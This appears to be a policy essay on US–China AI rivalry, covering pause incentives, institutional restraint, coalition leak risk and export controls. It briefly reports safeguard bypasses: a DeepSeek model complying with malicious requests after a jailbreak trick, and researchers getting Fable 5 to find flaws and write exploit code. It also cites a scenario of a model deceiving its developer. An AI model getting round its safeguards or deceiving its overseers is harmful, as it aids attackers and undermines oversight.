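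Parity could also make a pause more attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either stop completely or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that victory is worth 1, defeat 0.2 and catastrophe 0. A state that is sure to win expects 0.85 from racing, so it will agree to stop only if a pause is worth more than that. A state with even odds expects 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, and one that is sure to lose expects 0.17. When the gap is wide, the trailing state has good reason to want a pause but the leader may not, while at parity both might accept one. Anthropic, by contrast, expects safety talks to go best when the American lead is large. Such a lead may give Washington more influence over China's actions, but it also gives Washington less reason to accept limits of its own.

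### Does a lead make the leader more careful?

Anthropic warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. Amodei made a similar case in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months of it making its systems safe, but that if the two countries were level, it would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate.

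As part of its evidence, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests after testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, including stolen American ones that run without safeguards, but they do not show that American companies become more careful when China is further behind.

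American companies also race one another. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a law could bind all of them, whereas nobody can impose one on both the United States and China. But he accepted that fear of China is a strong argument against such laws, and politicians can use it no matter how large the lead is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration already cites the risk of losing ground to competitors when it opposes regulation, even though the United States is ahead. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. An administration that wants the largest possible lead may also be unwilling to give up six months of it for safety work.

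A country can keep racing after its rival has dropped out, as the United States did when it built the first atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it favoured speed over safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. By the end of 1944, American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but work continued at full speed. The United States was still at war with Japan, which gave it another reason to hurry. A government that is ahead in AI could probably also find a reason to keep hurrying.

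The AI Futures Project explored this choice in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario. China steals the weights of a leading American model early in 2027, the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. Later that year, the American company finds signs that its newest model is deceiving it, while China is only about two months behind. The scenario has two endings, both of which start from that same lead. In one, the company and the government keep using the suspect model, which eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down, replace it with a safer model and stay in control.

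## Can restraint and shared institutions make an AI lead acceptable?

A state that leads in AI could try to make its lead less threatening as well as larger. The United States did something like this with its allies after the Second World War. It was far stronger than any of them, yet most of them wanted more American involvement in their security. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argues that this was because the United States practiced strategic restraint, deliberately accepting limits on its power, and because institutions made those limits hard to abandon. If the same approach worked with China, democracies might keep a lead without giving Beijing more reason to arm.

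### How a leader reassures weaker states

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, compares winning a major war to receiving a windfall. With its new power, the winner can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to build a lasting order that they accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. In 1945, for example, a French official could worry both that Washington would dictate France's policies and that American troops would go home and leave France to face Germany and the Soviet Union alone.

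The leader can reduce both fears through institutional binding, which means joining alliances and other bodies that limit how it uses its power and are hard to leave. It gives up some immediate gains in return for an order that suits it and may outlast the peak of its power. Weaker states give up some independence but gain a voice in decisions. Ikenberry writes that such institutions "limit the returns to power", and compares them to a constitution, under which a party can accept losing an election because the winners cannot take everything or make their victory permanent.

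He expects this bargain to be easier when the gap in power is large, because the leader then has more to offer weaker states, and they have more to fear from it. He also expects it to work better among democracies, since foreigners can see how a democratic government makes decisions and can lobby it. Britain tried to build such an order in 1815, but its partners were mostly monarchies that could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander I's eccentric, personal foreign policy made Russia's promises especially hard to rely on.

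### What restraint achieved after 1945

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry's chapter *Crisis of the Old Order* describes a bargain in which Washington supplied security and open markets to states that accepted its leadership. West Germany and Japan, which the United States had just defeated, became two of the world's three largest economies.

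Allies could also refuse American requests. President Charles de Gaulle told American forces to leave France in 1966, and they left within about a year. The Soviet Union, by contrast, invaded Czechoslovakia with several of its allies in 1968 after the country's communist government tried to reform itself.

Most of these institutions did not bind the United States to the Soviet Union. Moscow had a veto in the UN Security Council, which stopped others from using the council against it but did little to restrain either superpower. The Soviet Union turned down American aid in 1947 and stayed out of the IMF. NATO reassured France partly by committing American troops to Europe, but those troops also made the United States more threatening to Moscow. A coalition of democracies that shared AI would probably also reassure its members while alarming China.

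Ikenberry does claim one success with a rival. He argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO in 1990 partly because Western institutions made them less afraid that the West would exploit their weakness. But the Soviets also needed Western money and had few good ways to prevent unification, so it is hard to say how much the institutions contributed.

In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. The treaty on Germany that September restricted foreign troops in the former East Germany but did not rule out new members further east. Historians still disagree about whether Baker had made a promise. If he had, Russia was too weak by the end of the decade to enforce it.

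### Can an institution bind a state that is stronger than it?

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praised Ikenberry's work but doubted that institutions could bind a very strong state. *Institutionalized Disagreement*, by Jervis, Nau and Schweller, sets out his objection that an institution can't be both independent of strong states and able to bind them. Washington can use an institution it controls to bind weaker states, but nobody has the power to enforce the rules of one it doesn't control against it. Schweller thought America's allies declined to balance against it because they trusted its intentions, and that the institutions lasted because of this trust.

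John Mearsheimer had made a broader version of the argument in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95), that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. Layne thinks overwhelming power alarms other states whatever the leader intends. He expects even American allies, who do not fear an American attack, to engage in "leash-slipping", building up their forces so they can act independently.

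The invasion of Iraq in 2003 seemed to prove the critics right. The United States went to war without the Security Council's authorization and over the objections of France and Germany, two of its main NATO allies. The institutions made the war harder for Washington, but they did not stop a government that had already decided to invade. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory, and the United States had to supply most of the soldiers and money itself.

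In *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War* (2017), Deudney and Ikenberry reply that the war was mainly meant to preserve American primacy, a realist aim, and not to spread liberal values. This may clear liberalism of blame, but it doesn't show that institutions can restrain a leader that wants primacy. *After Victory* contains a better answer, because Ikenberry never claimed that a leader must restrain itself, only that the most enduringly powerful states work through institutions. On this view, Iraq was a damaging mistake of the kind he had warned against. That is a reasonable defence of his advice, but it leaves the leader free to ignore the limits when it wants to. His *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) describes the Trump administration as carrying out a "radical assault" on the postwar order, so by his own account the leader can also turn against the institutions it built.

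Robert Jervis thought Schweller looked for the effects of institutions too late, at the moment when a government decides whether to break a rule. By then, institutions may already have changed what the government wants and can do. Germany has no nuclear weapons, for example, partly because NATO gave West Germany security and a part in nuclear planning. Jervis still found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry about the United States, which is powerful and isolated enough to resist much of this influence.

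Schweller proposed a way to test the disagreement. If institutions slowly change what states want, states should break the rules less often over time, even while the leader declines. Since 2002, the American lead over China has shrunk, Washington has become more willing to use economic and military pressure on its partners, and Russia has invaded Ukraine. These cases favour Schweller, though a fair test would also have to count the rules that states kept.

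Henry Nau, the third participant, argued that America's allies tolerate its military strength because they share its ideas about when a government may legitimately use force. If he is right, shared institutions would reassure China much less than they reassured France. Some AI proposals make reassuring China even harder, because they require members to give up practices that the Chinese government considers essential to its rule.

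### An offer to a rival: the Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to restrain itself for the benefit of a rival that lacked its most powerful technology. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's appointee to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. The authority would also license safer activities and inspect all countries. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share what it knew.

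Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed doing this in the opposite order:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control of mines and plants | A treaty that bans atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once the controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Checking | An international authority owns the plants and sends inspectors | Each government enforces the ban at home |
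| Punishment | No country can veto it | The great powers keep their veto |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and hand over its atomic project while the United States still had bombs. Even after Washington had disposed of them, American scientists would have known how to build more, and Soviet scientists might not have. The authority would have owned plants on Soviet territory, and countries friendly to Washington would probably have held a majority in it. The plan set no date for the United States to disarm. On 1 July, while the negotiations continued, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

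The Soviet plan was equally risky for Washington, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs within months and then rely on a secretive police state to report its own violations. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. Better terms might not have led to an agreement, since Stalin had already made a Soviet bomb his highest priority.

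The most important lesson for AI is that a trailing state has little reason to give up its own programme first in return for later restraint by the leader. Aschenbrenner proposes a deal in which China would accept this order.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, on which Baruch based his plan, included one safeguard that did not depend on anyone's good faith. It would have spread atomic plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants of their own. Governments could do the same with large AI data centres. But a government that seized a data centre could use it much sooner than one that seized a uranium plant, because it could start running models on the chips straight away.

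### Why AI could weaken the leader's promises

In Ikenberry's account, a leading state accepts limits partly because it expects to decline, and institutions let it keep some influence after its advantage fades. The leader in Anthropic's favourable scenario expects its advantage to grow, so it has less reason to make this bargain and more reason to break it later.

In the bargaining model used in earlier sections, the leader keeps its promise only while the share it has left is worth at least as much to it as war. If it would win a prize worth 1 with probability *w*, at a cost of *c*, the largest promise it would keep is 1 − *w* + *c*. If *c* stays the same, this limit falls by as much as *w* rises.

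| Leader's chance of winning | Largest promise it would keep, if war costs it 0.1 | If war costs it 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

AI could move the leader down the table by making victory more likely, and to the right by replacing soldiers with machines. If the leader were certain to win and would lose almost nothing by fighting, there would be almost nothing it could credibly promise.

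An institution helps if leaving it would hurt the leader. Suppose that a leader who broke a promise would also lose 0.15 in trade and allies. Every figure in the table then rises by 0.15, so a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning could credibly promise 0.35 instead of 0.20. That is more than the small guarantee that would have prevented war in the earlier ten-period example. But the penalty depends on how much the leader needs other countries. If AI and robots let the United States make its own chips and most other goods, losing its partners would hurt it less, and the institution would restrain it less.

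Governments also keep promises for reasons that the model leaves out, such as their own laws, voters and reputation, but these reasons do not always prevail. In 1972, when the superpowers were roughly equal in nuclear arms, they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their missile defences and which each could check by satellite. The United States lawfully withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia could do little in response.

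### What an AI leader could offer

The main proposals differ in who makes the commitment and in how easily China could check it:

| Proposal | Who makes the commitment | What they commit to | How China could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit sharing | The leading government or its companies | Money, medicines or access to AI | Easily, by counting what arrives |
| Multinational project | Member governments | Joint control of the most advanced AI | From inside if it is a member, and otherwise hardly at all |
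| Open global investment | Companies and the government that hosts them | Shares and dividends for foreigners | Through accounts and dividends, which do not show military uses |
| Embedded evaluators | AI companies | Safety practices and limits on pace | By trusting the evaluators or sending its own |
| Limits on military use | Governments | Human control of weapons | Hardly at all |

Benefit sharing is the simplest option, and it includes the "carrot" in Amodei's entente. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that AI companies sign contracts, before they know which of them, if any, will make enormous profits, to give away part of those profits. Signing costs a company little on average because it will probably never have to pay. But courts in the leader's country would have to enforce the contracts, and its government could change the law. The leader could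 also stop supplying AI over the internet at any time.

Benefits are more reassuring when the leader cannot take them back, but the ones a leader is most willing to share are often the easiest to cut off. Chips already in a Chinese data centre are worth more to Beijing than a promise of AI services next year, because China would keep them if relations broke down. They would also help China catch up, which is why most plans for a democratic lead withhold them.

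Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, proposes a more binding arrangement in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, which the United States founded with ten other countries in 1964, built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. The United States began with 61 percent of the votes, but a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member's share at 40 percent. The leader therefore gave up its majority within a decade, which makes Intelsat a good example of restraint that lasted.

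The United States could not have built a useful satellite network alone because it needed ground stations in many countries, and this gave Intelsat's other members leverage. Partners in an AI project would have similar leverage only while the leader needed their chips, equipment or electricity. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat and helped to found a competing organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. If China likewise stayed out of an AI project, the limits on American votes would reassure the other members but not China.

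In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Chinese investors would profit from an American success, which would raise China's share of the benefits without a new international body. The proposal's weak point is that Washington could freeze Chinese shareholdings, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Minority shareholders would also have no say over how the military uses a model.

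In his pacing plan, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step towards making limits on the pace of development verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, so they could notice if the company was moving faster than it had agreed to. But METR, the organization he names as an example, is American, so Chinese officials may not believe its reports. Its evaluators would also be checking companies, not secret government projects.

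China might trust its own inspectors more, but an inspector who understood a training process well enough to check it could also take home the insights that American companies are trying to protect. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many agreements fail because the information that proves compliance also makes the inspected side vulnerable. Inspectors could reduce this risk by checking how many chips a data centre has and how much electricity it uses, without looking at the models. That would be enough to enforce a limit on computing power, but not on how anyone uses it.

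Limits on military use are even harder to verify. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already had strong reasons to want this, so neither gave up much by agreeing. Neither can tell from outside whether the other's officers are making decisions themselves or approving whatever a machine recommends.

### The US–China AI dialogue

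American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the dialogue covers both risks and benefits. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House expected it to meet by November.

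In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

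The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. It also reports that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the new restrictions earlier that week. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent's account of an agreement that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but does not define which actions are major. The Romanian outlet Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* ("Trump reveals what he and Xi Jinping discussed in private") reports that Trump told NBC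 he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them.

None of this yet limits how far the United States can pull ahead or lets China check what American developers are doing. But shared testing methods would be useful if the two countries later agreed on stricter limits, because inspectors would need a common way to measure a model's abilities. A direct channel between the governments could also stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack.

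The channel between Washington and Beijing will be most useful for the incidents a government is most embarrassed to admit. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese computer systems, Washington would have to decide within hours whether to admit what its models had done, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it.

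## How many allies can a democratic AI coalition include before it leaks?

A coalition of democracies needs members that can supply what the United States lacks, such as Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. Each new member also brings customers and political support, and leaves China with one fewer neutral supplier. But each member also adds people who know the coalition's secrets, buildings that hold its technology, and another set of laws for smugglers to exploit.

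### How the risk adds up

Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak each year. With *n* members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Members | At least one leak in a year | At least one in five years | Expected leaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 33% | 87% | 0.4 |
| 40 | 55% | 98% | 0.8 |

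Nobody has measured the real leak rate. The more useful column depends on what the members share. If they share a file, such as a model's weights, the chance of at least one leak is the right measure, because the first leak gives away nearly everything. If they share chips, the expected number of leaks is more useful, because every smuggled shipment adds to the loss.

Members are unlikely to be equally secure. If 19 members each have a 1 percent risk of leaking and one has a 20 percent risk, the chance of at least one leak is 34 percent, about the same as for 20 members at 2 percent. Leaving out the weak member cuts this to 17 percent, while leaving out one of the others only cuts it to 33 percent. Choosing members carefully can therefore reduce the risk more than keeping the coalition small.

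The risks are also unlikely to be independent. If 20 members use one shared system and each has a 2 percent chance of letting a thief in, the chance of a break-in is still 33 percent, but the thief can take everyone's secrets through the least careful member. If only one well-guarded site holds the secrets and members can't access it directly, the number of members matters much less.

Tiered access is a compromise in which, for example, five members could hold the weights while 15 others use the model over the internet. The chance of losing the weights would then be 10 percent, instead of 33 percent if all 20 held them. There would still be a 26 percent chance of at least one leak among the outer members, but a leak from them would give away less.

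Countries in a lower tier may resent being there. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners could buy almost freely, while Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, faced limits. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, partly because it thought downgrading dozens of countries would damage relations with them.

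Countries outside a coalition can leak technology too. Membership may reduce the risk from a country that already makes something China needs, because it commits that country to export controls. But if a country has no sensitive technology until the coalition supplies some, membership can only add to the risk.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain and the United States shared atomic research, stopped, and started again within 15 years. British research helped persuade Washington in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but by early 1943 the American project was far larger and its leaders saw little to gain from telling the British more. Churchill pressed Roosevelt to resume the exchange, and in August 1943 they signed the Quebec Agreement. The two countries promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving others information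 about it.

Klaus Fuchs arrived in December 1943 with the British Mission, the scientists Britain sent to join the American atomic bomb project, and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. He had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941. British security officers had received reports that he was a communist but cleared him anyway, and General Groves accepted their assurances. Fuchs's information probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its own bomb, so one ally's poor vetting did a lot of damage.

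But excluding the British would not have stopped every leak. Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer all spied at Los Alamos, and all three were American. The project would also have lost good scientists. Rudolf Peierls and several of his British colleagues worked on implosion, the hardest part of the plutonium bomb.

Congress ended most of the sharing with the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act prohibited giving atomic secrets to any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret. The arrest that March of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union in Canada, had strengthened the case for secrecy in Congress. By August, Fuchs had passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and nobody would identify him as a spy for another three years.

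Britain built the bomb despite the cut-off. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build one, and Britain tested it off the Australian coast in October 1952. Ministers also wanted a bomb for status and to avoid depending on Washington, so they might have built one even if the sharing had continued. But the McMahon Act forced British scientists to repeat work that some of them had done at Los Alamos.

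The two governments discussed closer cooperation in 1949, but Fuchs's arrest early the next year badly damaged the talks. By the end of 1957 Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite. In 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, and only Britain qualified at the time. The two countries signed a new agreement that July.

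The 1958 rule limited how much more a leak from Britain could reveal, because Britain already knew how to build both atomic and hydrogen bombs. But the rule also gave other allies a reason to start their own nuclear programmes. A similar rule for AI would encourage allies to build frontier models to qualify for American secrets, and each new project would give Chinese spies another target.

### Export controls among 17 countries

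From 1950 to 1994 Western governments coordinated their restrictions on sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They had to agree unanimously on which goods to restrict, but the committee was not based on a treaty, and each government issued licences and punished violations under its own laws.

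CoCom needed many members because several countries made the goods the Soviet Union wanted. If the United States alone had refused to sell a machine tool, a Japanese or West German company could have supplied one. In *Economic Containment* (1992), Michael Mastanduno finds that the allies were willing to restrict goods with clear military uses but resisted broader American attempts to weaken the Soviet economy. With a longer list of banned goods, they would have lost more trade and their companies would have had more reason to cheat.

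The best-known violation involved companies in two member countries. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them. Both companies told their governments they were exporting simpler equipment that the rules allowed.

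An employee of a trading company involved in Toshiba Machine's sale reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The Japanese police made arrests only in 1987, after pressure from Washington. A court later fined the company 2 million yen, or about $16,000, for a sale worth roughly $17 million.

The machines helped the Soviet Union make quieter propellers, though its submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. Congress banned some imports from the companies responsible, and Japan increased its penalties and hired more inspectors. The United States could punish the companies because they wanted to sell to Americans, and it would have had less leverage over a company with no American business.

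Norwegian investigators found that companies in other CoCom countries, including France, had made similar sales. The Toshiba case was discovered because an insider reported it, so other violations probably went undetected.

Since 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement has done part of CoCom's work. It has 42 members, including Russia, and no member can veto another's sale. The wider membership makes it useful for exchanging information about arms sales, but it cannot deny technology to Russia the way CoCom denied it to the Soviet Union.

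### The coalition Washington is building

Amodei's plan to start with the closest democracies would give the coalition time to find weaknesses before it grew. But shared values do not guarantee good security, as Britain showed when it cleared Fuchs for secret work.

The United States has already organized a broader group, Pax Silica, to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) reports that seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. There were 25 signatories by August 2026. The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and Paraguay became the 26th signatory in October, according to ABC Color's *Gobierno firma con EE.UU. ceder energía y tierras raras para centros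 IA* (2026) ("Government signs deal with the US to provide energy and rare earths for AI centres").

Pax Silica chooses its members more for what they can supply than for how they are governed. Paraguay offers hydroelectric power and minerals. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan have signed though they are not democracies. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, attended the group's June summit without being a signatory, according to the Taiwanese technology site TechNews.

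The founding declaration commits its signatories to very little. Startmag, an Italian news site, describes it as a declaration of intent rather than a binding treaty, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, complains that the criteria for joining are unclear and the commitments vague. Vague commitments make the group easier to expand, but they give Washington little to enforce if a member lets technology leak.

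On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which calls protecting sensitive technology a "shared endeavor". The declaration covers goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) reports that one of five proposed working groups will deal with security. But the declaration provides for no inspections or penalties, so it is weaker than CoCom, whose members at least had a common list and a veto.

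If each member had a 2 percent chance of a leak in a year, a coalition of ten countries would have an 18 percent chance of at least one, and a coalition of 26 would have a 41 percent chance. These figures would overstate Pax Silica's current risk, because joining does not entitle a country to the weights of American models. They would be more relevant if the group started sharing weights.

### Renting chips just outside the border

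A coalition can also leak through a country that never joined it. Until the United States tightened its rules, a Chinese company could rent restricted chips abroad, train a model there and bring the weights home.

The Wall Street Journal described one such operation in June 2025. Four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with about 80 terabytes of training data on 60 hard drives in their luggage. They planned to use about 300 rented servers containing Nvidia chips and take the results back to China. Their company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore but switched to a Malaysian one as scrutiny in Singapore increased. Singapore later became a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but Malaysia has not joined.

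That November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were also training models in Southeast Asian data centres. Unlike Toshiba Machine, a company that rents out chips this way may not have to lie to anyone. A data centre in Malaysia can comply with Malaysian law and still give a Chinese developer most of what the export controls were meant to deny it.

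The American licence requirement of 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap without Malaysia joining a coalition. It depends on data centre owners finding out who really controls their customers, which is hard if a Chinese company uses a local subsidiary. If Malaysia joined and enforced the rule itself, its officials could inspect company records and buildings. But Malaysia would also have to turn away paying customers, so Washington would probably have to offer something in return.

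### When Washington cut off everyone else

In June 2026 the United States tried to prevent a leak by excluding all foreigners. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day it released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, but only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

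The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

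Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In its tests, several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and wrote an equivalent demonstration. If those tests were sound, withholding Fable 5 for this reason denied China nothing it did not already have. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders compare the two accounts.

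Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what the company had changed to address concerns about foreign nationals' access.

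The order made no exception for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet British users lost access to the model on the same terms as Chinese users. The United States had treated Britain similarly in 1946, when the McMahon Act cut it off from nuclear research to which it had contributed, though that ban lasted much longer.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak. A ban on foreigners in the wartime atomic project would have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor in 1942, but not Hall. It would also have excluded Fuchs, so a ban can stop a serious leak, but only by keeping out many people who would never leak.

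### What could each kind of sharing give away?

A coalition does not have to share everything with every member. The damage from a leak depends on what the member had:

| What members share | What a leak gives China | What the leader can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A complete model without its safeguards | Very little, because it cannot recall a copy |
| Hosted access | Temporary use, and answers for distillation | Close the account, though China keeps the answers |
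| Chips | Computing power for as long as the chips are useful | Stop further sales |
| Safety standards | Better ways to test and protect models | Usually nothing, because the leak may help everyone |

Model weights are the most dangerous to spread because even the smallest member can lose the whole model if it has one copy, while it can lose only as many chips as it holds. A coalition can also start with a small shipment of chips, check that they stay where they should, and then send more.

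With hosted access, members use a model that stays in the leader's data centres. This can extend to many more countries because the operator can watch for suspicious use and limit how much each customer uses the model. Distillation remains a risk, but these limits slow it.

Safety standards can be shared the most widely. Anthropic has proposed scoring each way around a model's safeguards by how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Publishing that scale would reveal almost nothing dangerous, although publishing a detailed report of an unfixed weakness would be dangerous. A common scale might help governments agree when a weakness is serious enough to justify restricting a model, and make an order like the one in June less likely.

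The drawback of hosted access is that the leader can withdraw it. The United States dealt with a related problem in the Cold War by stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries while keeping them in American custody. A coalition could similarly put encrypted weights in guarded data centres abroad. Members would depend less on distant data centres but would still need American permission to run the models. A thief would also have more sites to attack.

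An allied government that wants to avoid another cut-off like the one in June will want a copy of the model that it can run by itself. Each copy the coalition hands out gives China another chance to steal the model.
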